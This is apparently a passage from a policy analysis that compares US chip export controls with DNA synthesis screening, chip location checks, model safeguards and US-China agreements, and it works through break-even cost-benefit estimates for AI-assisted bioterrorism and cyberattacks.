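Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy synthetic DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. If every supplier did this well, an amateur would have trouble getting the DNA even with perfect instructions from an AI model.

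The invented figures used earlier for an amateur attacker show why screening is attractive. He had a 20 per cent chance of getting the materials, and AI raised his overall chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 360. If screening cut his chance of getting the materials to 5 per cent, his overall chance with AI would fall to about 1 in 1,440, which is lower than it was without AI. Screening would reduce his chance by the same proportion whether he used an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook.

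Screening has gaps in practice. A 2024 White House policy required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. Some suppliers do not screen, and laboratories can buy machines that make DNA themselves. AI may also help attackers disguise what they are ordering. Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Suppliers will probably have to keep updating it as design tools improve.

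Screening adds a little delay and expense to ordinary research, a small burden compared with that of the chip controls. It targets people who must buy from a commercial supplier, so it would hardly affect a state with its own laboratories. It does nothing about hacking, and chemical weapons need separate checks on ingredients. But it is better suited than a limit on chips to the danger that officials cited in December 2024, an untrained person helped by a model.

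### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would make exporters keep track of their chips. One method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only this chip can answer and times the reply. If the reply takes t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no further away than

d = v × t / 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. However, a slow reply may only mean a bad connection, and a smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, in which case the seller would know that something was wrong but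 not where the chip had gone.

Regular checks should still help, because they would reveal missing chips within days, whereas investigators took months to begin examining Megaspeed's records. Exporters would have to pay for the system, and buyers may distrust it. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its H20 chips contained hidden access or tracking features.

Location checks cannot replace export controls, because they are useful only if the United States restricts chip exports. They also do not show who is renting a chip that has stayed in a permitted location. The Institute for Progress expected China to get 7 per cent of its computing power from smuggling. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, losing that share would delay Chinese developers by about two weeks. The checks may matter more if the November rule pushes Chinese companies from renting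 chips towards smuggling them.

### Negotiated limits

China could do more than any American agency to keep dangerous Chinese models off the internet. Compliance Week points out that Beijing has had rules since 2023 on what developers must do before releasing a model, and that it would need to add little to cover dangerous capabilities. The American and Chinese governments could agree to test models for hacking and biological skills before release, and to hold back the weights of models that test above a set level.

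A limit on publishing model weights would be fairly easy to verify. If a Chinese company posted the weights of a forbidden model, American testers could download them the same day. A limit on secret training would require inspectors to count chips and find hidden data centres, which makes the comparison with nuclear arms control much harder to apply.

An article in Tech Policy Press urges the United States and China to use their new AI dialogue to end a fight in which each restricts the other's access to models. The two sides may want different things from the dialogue. In Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Chinese policy analyst who has taken part in unofficial talks writes that the Chinese side thinks of "AI safety" mainly as a matter of American chip restrictions, model registration and content control. Americans who want to discuss engineered viruses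 may therefore be asked about chip restrictions first.

An agreement might require lifting some of the chip controls. If China did withhold the most dangerous model weights from release, that might be a good trade for anyone mainly worried about terrorism, but a bad one for anyone mainly worried about the Chinese military. An agreement would not stop either government's intelligence services from using the models it had trained. Other countries would also need to join before long, since cheaper training will let more developers build equally capable models.

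### Models trained abroad

Supporters of chip controls have a good objection to most of these proposals, because American filters, account checks and security rules apply only to American models. If Moonshot or DeepSeek trains an equally capable model and publishes the weights, an attacker can use it and avoid all these measures. Supporters argue that only a shortage of chips can delay the release of such a model.

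A short formula shows how much of this is right. Someone who cannot train a frontier model gets a dangerous ability at time

T = min(A, B)

where A is when an American model becomes available to him, through weak safeguards, theft or open publication, and B is when a comparable foreign model does. Chip controls can only change B, while safeguards and weight security mainly change A. If criminals can trick an American model after one month, delaying the Chinese one from the fourth month to the eighth achieves nothing for them. If the American safeguards hold, those four months are a real gain. Supporters are therefore right that safeguards stop mattering once B arrives, but the chip controls need good safeguards just as much.

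The availability of downloadable models is a strong argument against relying on filters to stop lone actors and small groups, because some of these models will answer questions that Claude refuses. It is a weak argument against DNA screening, since a model cannot fill an order for synthetic DNA.

Criminal gangs can afford the hardware to run open-weight models, so these models suit them well. In July 2026, safeguards on American models still denied gangs some capability, because the open-weight Kimi K3 was much worse than the best closed models at exploiting browser flaws. That gap may not last long into 2027. Once it closes, the most important measure will be fixing software quickly, which works against attacks using any model.

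State intelligence services are harder to stop with other measures. A government that has a capable domestic model does not need an American account, and no DNA supplier can block it. The argument for export controls almost entirely holds here, but a chip shortage mainly limits very large campaigns, because a government can give its spies first use of the chips it has. Better defences at home help against campaigns of any size.

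The argument applies most to foreign AI laboratories. Account checks can make it harder for them to distill models, and securing model weights can keep them from stealing models, but neither prevents them from training their own. Only chip controls or an agreement with their government can do much to limit that training.

Even so, the chip controls did not prevent K3 from being trained and published. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI and that the United States should regulate it better at home. The history of encryption supports them. Washington restricted strong encryption as a weapon in the 1990s, but the methods spread anyway through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 it had dropped most of the restrictions. Chips are much harder to copy than software, so controls on them can still delay the spread of AI somewhat. But once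 a model's weights are public, they can be copied like software, so the encryption precedent fits them better.

### Measures against users

The ratings below are judgements from this evidence, and "compute controls" are included for comparison.

| Measure | Lone actors and small groups | Criminal gangs | State intelligence services | Foreign AI laboratories | Cost, and relation to compute controls |
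|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute controls | Delay, if American models are well guarded | Delay, on the same condition | Limit the scale of attacks | Delay of perhaps two to six months | High |
| Licences for access to a model | Block that model while in force | Block that model, except through stolen accounts | Little effect if they have a good domestic model | Interrupt distillation | High for all users; no replacement |
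| Weight security | Prevents leaks | Prevents leaks | Strong until the first theft | Denies stolen models | Moderate; compute controls need it |
| Safeguards and customer checks | Good until a comparable open-weight model appears | Partial | Partial | Make distillation harder | Some lost legitimate work; compute controls need them |
| Early access for defenders | Good against hacking where organisations install fixes | The same | Partial | None | Low; gains from any delay |
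| DNA screening | Good for biology if most suppliers take part | The same | Little | None | Low; works without compute controls |
| Chip location checks | Almost none | Almost none | Small | Small, by reducing smuggling | Moderate; useless without compute controls |
| Agreement not to publish dangerous weights | Good while it holds | Good while it holds | None | Restricts publication, not training | Possibly some relaxation of compute controls |

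## A worked assessment with numbers

Whether the controls prevent more harm than they cause depends on several quantities that nobody knows well. A break-even calculation, like the simpler one used earlier to discuss precaution, shows how large the least certain of them would have to be for the harm prevented to equal the harm caused. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, applied this method to a proposed American rule on travel documents at land borders. They put the expected losses from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year and found that the rule would break even if it cut them by 7 to 13 per cent. If the expected losses were half as large, the percentage would have to double. They also warned that a break-even calculation doesn't predict how much a rule will reduce the risk.

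The same method works for chips, with inputs that are all illustrative.

### The break-even formula

Suppose the controls postpone one dangerous capability by D months. The harm averted is

B = s × p × H × D/12

Here p is how much the capability raises the yearly probability of a successful attack, and H is the damage the attack would cause. The variable s is the share of the added risk that comes from users who depend on restricted chips, including anyone waiting for a model that a Chinese developer has yet to train. The controls break even when B equals C, the cost of maintaining the delay.

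Take H = $1 trillion, s = 0.3, D = 6 and C = $10 billion. In billions of dollars,

p = C / (s × H × D/12) = 10 / (0.3 × 1,000 × 0.5) ≈ 0.067

So for the controls to break even, the capability would have to raise the annual chance of a trillion-dollar attack by 6.7 percentage points, or roughly one extra attack every fifteen years. This assumes that one year of controls, which costs $10 billion, postpones one such capability. If postponing it takes three years of controls, C rises to $30 billion and the break-even probability to 20 per cent.

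The share s excludes anyone who can trick an American chatbot into helping instead. LaTourrette and Willis similarly point out that protecting one target may only lead terrorists to attack another. If someone gives up on a biological weapon and builds a bomb, the estimate should count only the difference in harm between the two.

### A small group seeking a biological weapon

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most useful published estimate. Righetti multiplied the number of people with relevant training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would get past the practical obstacles, the tiny share who would try, and the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic. If AI enabled another 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and gave them satisfactory attack plans,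 he estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. That would mean about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion. Eleven reviewers gave lower median estimates, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The current risk is not necessarily 1.5 per cent, because most of the experts expected such a score only after 2030 and may have imagined a more capable model achieving it. Righetti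 also helped write the full study (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), so the two estimates are not independent.

Both depend on AI reaching a stated level of skill. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found nothing close to a gain of 10 percentage points, and no comparable trial has tested stronger models. If the delayed model has only a 50% chance of reaching Righetti's level, p should be half as large.

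Natural pandemics are the best guide to H. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) cite Covid-19 losses of 7 to 13 million excess deaths, $13.8 trillion in output, and $10 trillion to $17 trillion in future earnings because of disrupted schooling. The insurance market Lloyd's (2024) modelled a future pandemic with losses of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion over five years. An attack could cause a smaller epidemic than these.

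If p = 0.85 per cent (Righetti's increase), H = $10 trillion, s = 0.3 and D = 4 (the middle of the estimated delay), then B is $8.5 billion. The break-even probability is 1.0 per cent a year. Righetti's estimate is just below this, his reviewers' estimate is half of it, and the survey's increase of 1.2 points is just above it.

### Criminal gangs

Some gang succeeds every day, so p is effectively 1 and H becomes the extra loss in a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a baseline of $500 billion a year for harm from cyberattacks, a figure it labels illustrative. If a new capability raised that harm by a tenth, H would be $50 billion. Gangs can also use stolen American accounts, so s should be lower than for the small group, say 0.2. With D = 4, B is $3.3 billion. For the controls to break even on gangs alone, the capability would have to add $150 billion a year to the damage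 gangs cause.

A tenth may be too low. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine attack scenarios. They calculated expected losses in each by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts, their success rate and the damage per success, and found that the AI of autumn 2025 raised losses in seven. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The other estimates came from a Claude model playing cybersecurity experts. Where both made estimates, the humans' estimates of the increase were much larger, in some comparisons by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and did not allow for improving defences.

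Nor are the losses always only financial. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that ransomware led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency in 2022.

### A state cyber service

Lloyd's (2023) modelled an attack on a major payments system that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. It gave the three levels of severity probabilities of 3.32, 0.50 and 0.12 per cent. In its announcement, Lloyd's describes these as probabilities over the next five years, but it also calls the first a 1-in-30-year event, which would make 3.32 per cent a yearly probability. The total yearly probability is therefore either about 4 per cent or about 0.8 per cent. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* adds that British government research also judged a catastrophic attack on the financial system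 unlikely.

Suppose AI raises the 4 per cent by half, so p is 2 per cent. A Chinese service that wants a model no American company can observe has to wait for a Chinese one, so s might be 0.6. But its government can give it first use of scarce chips, so D might be only 2. B is then $7 billion, and the break-even probability is 2.9 per cent. On the five-year reading, p would be 0.4 per cent and B would be $1.4 billion.

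Even these figures may be too high. Lloyd's estimates that China would lose $470 billion from such an attack, more than any country except the United States, which gives its government good reason not to launch one outside a war. Murray and colleagues also found that AI from autumn 2025 reduced the expected harm from espionage by the most capable services, because it might mislead skilled operators. However, part of that result came from how the simulated experts narrowed the range of uncertainty, and models have since become much better at hacking.

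| User | s | p | H | D (months) | B | Needed to cover $10 billion alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, biological weapon | 0.3 | 0.85% | $10 trillion | 4 | $8.5 billion | p of 1.0% |
| Criminal gangs | 0.2 | Certain | $50 billion | 4 | $3.3 billion | $150 billion of extra losses a year |
| State cyber service | 0.6 | 2% | $3.5 trillion | 2 | $7 billion | p of 2.9% |

None of the three benefits alone exceeds the cost, C. But the same controls delay all three capabilities, so the combined benefits can be compared with a single cost. They total $18.8 billion, well above C. With the reviewers' lower figure for biology and the five-year reading of Lloyd's probabilities, the total falls to $9.7 billion, just below C.

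### When delay only postpones the harm

These totals overstate the benefit of delay if defenders don't use the extra time. Suppose defenders start work only when attacks begin, so a capability stays dangerous for three years after it reaches attackers. A six-month delay then makes the dangerous period start six months later, but it still lasts three years.

To count the harm prevented for good, let Y be the number of years the danger lasts and r the fraction of it that defensive work during the delay removes. Then

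harm averted = s × p × H × (D/12 − D/12 + r × Y)

The first two terms cancel. Without the third, the only benefit is that the loss comes later. In the trillion-dollar example, with p at 6.7 per cent, the expected loss over three years caused by users who depend on restricted chips is $60 billion. At the 4 per cent discount rate that Glennerster and colleagues use, postponing that loss by six months is worth about $1.2 billion, far less than the $10 billion cost.

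If defenders start work as soon as an American model demonstrates the capability, the danger may end on the same date however late the Chinese model arrives. A six-month delay then removes a sixth of the three years of danger, so r × Y is 0.5 and the answer is again $10 billion. The simple formula therefore assumes that defenders use every month of the delay. The break-even probability rises from 6.7 to 22 per cent if they remove only a twentieth of the danger, and falls to 2.2 per cent if they remove half.

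*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) observes that society typically adapts to the risks of a new technology over time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, sees allowing time for this adaptation as the main purpose of any delay. She calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using these buffers well is more realistic than trying to stop the technology from spreading.

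In biology, r could be large. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought the yearly epidemic risk would reach 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought it would fall back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Those measures would remove nearly nine tenths of the added risk. If a delay were responsible for half of that reduction over three years, the benefit in the small-group case would rise from $8.5 billion to about $34 billion.

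But a published Chinese model would not have the safeguards, so protection would depend mostly on screening, and four months is a short time to pass a law requiring it. Screening that governments would have required by then anyway is also not a benefit of the controls.

The time could also be used to build vaccine factories. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that having capacity for 1.5 billion courses of Covid vaccine a year three months sooner would have been worth $1.3 trillion. They propose spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year on factories and supplies, enough to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world within six months. The initial cost equals six years of controls at $10 billion a year. Unlike the controls, the factories would also help against natural pandemics. Glennerster and colleagues estimate the chance of one at least as severe as Covid at about 1 per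 cent a year.

### Which inputs change the verdict

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the benefit. What matters is how far each could plausibly move. These results are for the small-group case, changing one input at a time:

| Input | Lower value | B | Higher value | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5% (Righetti's reviewers) | $5 billion | 1.2% (survey of experts) | $12 billion |
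| H | $3.3 trillion | $2.8 billion | $41.7 trillion (Lloyd's worst pandemic) | $35 billion |
| s | 0.05 | $1.4 billion | 0.6 | $17 billion |
| D | 0 months | Nothing | 6 months | $12.8 billion |

H depends heavily on the value assigned to a life, as its lower figure shows. Righetti's $100 billion for 12,000 deaths implies about $8.3 million each. Glennerster and colleagues use $1.3 million, a world average. At that value, the 2.5 million deaths that Righetti expects from an epidemic come to $3.3 trillion, not counting lost output. The value chosen also affects the costs. In the earlier invented example of a delayed medical treatment, the expected loss of 2,500 lives would add $3.3 billion to C at the lower value and $21 billion at the higher one.

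Critics can therefore focus on D and s, and supporters on p and H. A longer delay (D) or a larger s could roughly double the benefit, but the evidence is consistent with a D of zero, and s could be close to zero if attackers can easily misuse American models. Either would defeat the case for controls, however harmful the weapon. The inputs p and H could rise much more. Righetti's range for the chance of an epidemic with AI help is 0.15 to 13 per cent a year, and near the top of that range the benefits of the controls would be many times their cost.

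The cost, C, matters just as much, and there is no reliable estimate of it. Nvidia's lost sales in China come to $50 billion a year, more than the combined benefit of $18.8 billion, but lost sales overstate the loss to the economy.

### Where the method fails

The calculation is least reliable for the catastrophes people fear most. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from two groups to derive the yearly risk that an engineered pathogen kills everyone. The risk is 0.0002 per cent according to the superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and 0.0228 per cent according to the domain experts. If AI caused all of that risk and each of eight billion lives were valued at $1.3 million, controls with s = 0.3 and D = 4 would avert $2 billion of expected harm on the first estimate and $237 billion on the second. The verdict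 would depend entirely on which group to believe about an event that has never happened, and counting future generations would widen the gap in dollars.

Less extreme pandemics raise a similar problem. Glennerster and colleagues exclude any pandemic deadlier than the highest estimate for the 1918 flu, because small changes in the probability of the very worst outcomes can greatly change the average. Their estimates of expected annual losses still range from $350 billion to over $2.1 trillion, depending on their assumptions.

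When estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, it is more useful to ask which measures would be worth having even on the low estimate than to prepare for the worst case, as some people recommend. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticises American security agencies for preparing for the worst case after 2001, at a cost of over a trillion dollars in a decade, while neglecting how unlikely the worst cases were. The criticism is fair, but it does not provide the missing probability.

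The calculation leaves out several harms that can't be given a monetary value. Nobody can say how much Malaysia's or France's trust in American suppliers is worth, or how much the controls change the chance of a war over Taiwan. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country cut off from advanced models loses productivity and protection against cyberattacks. Some of these losses might be measurable one day, but leaving them out now treats them as zero.

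The formula also leaves out benefits unrelated to these weapons. Someone who thinks the controls preserve an American military advantage worth $50 billion a year would keep them even if B were zero. If the government would keep them for that reason alone, preventing AI-assisted attacks is an extra benefit at no extra cost, but not the justification for the controls.
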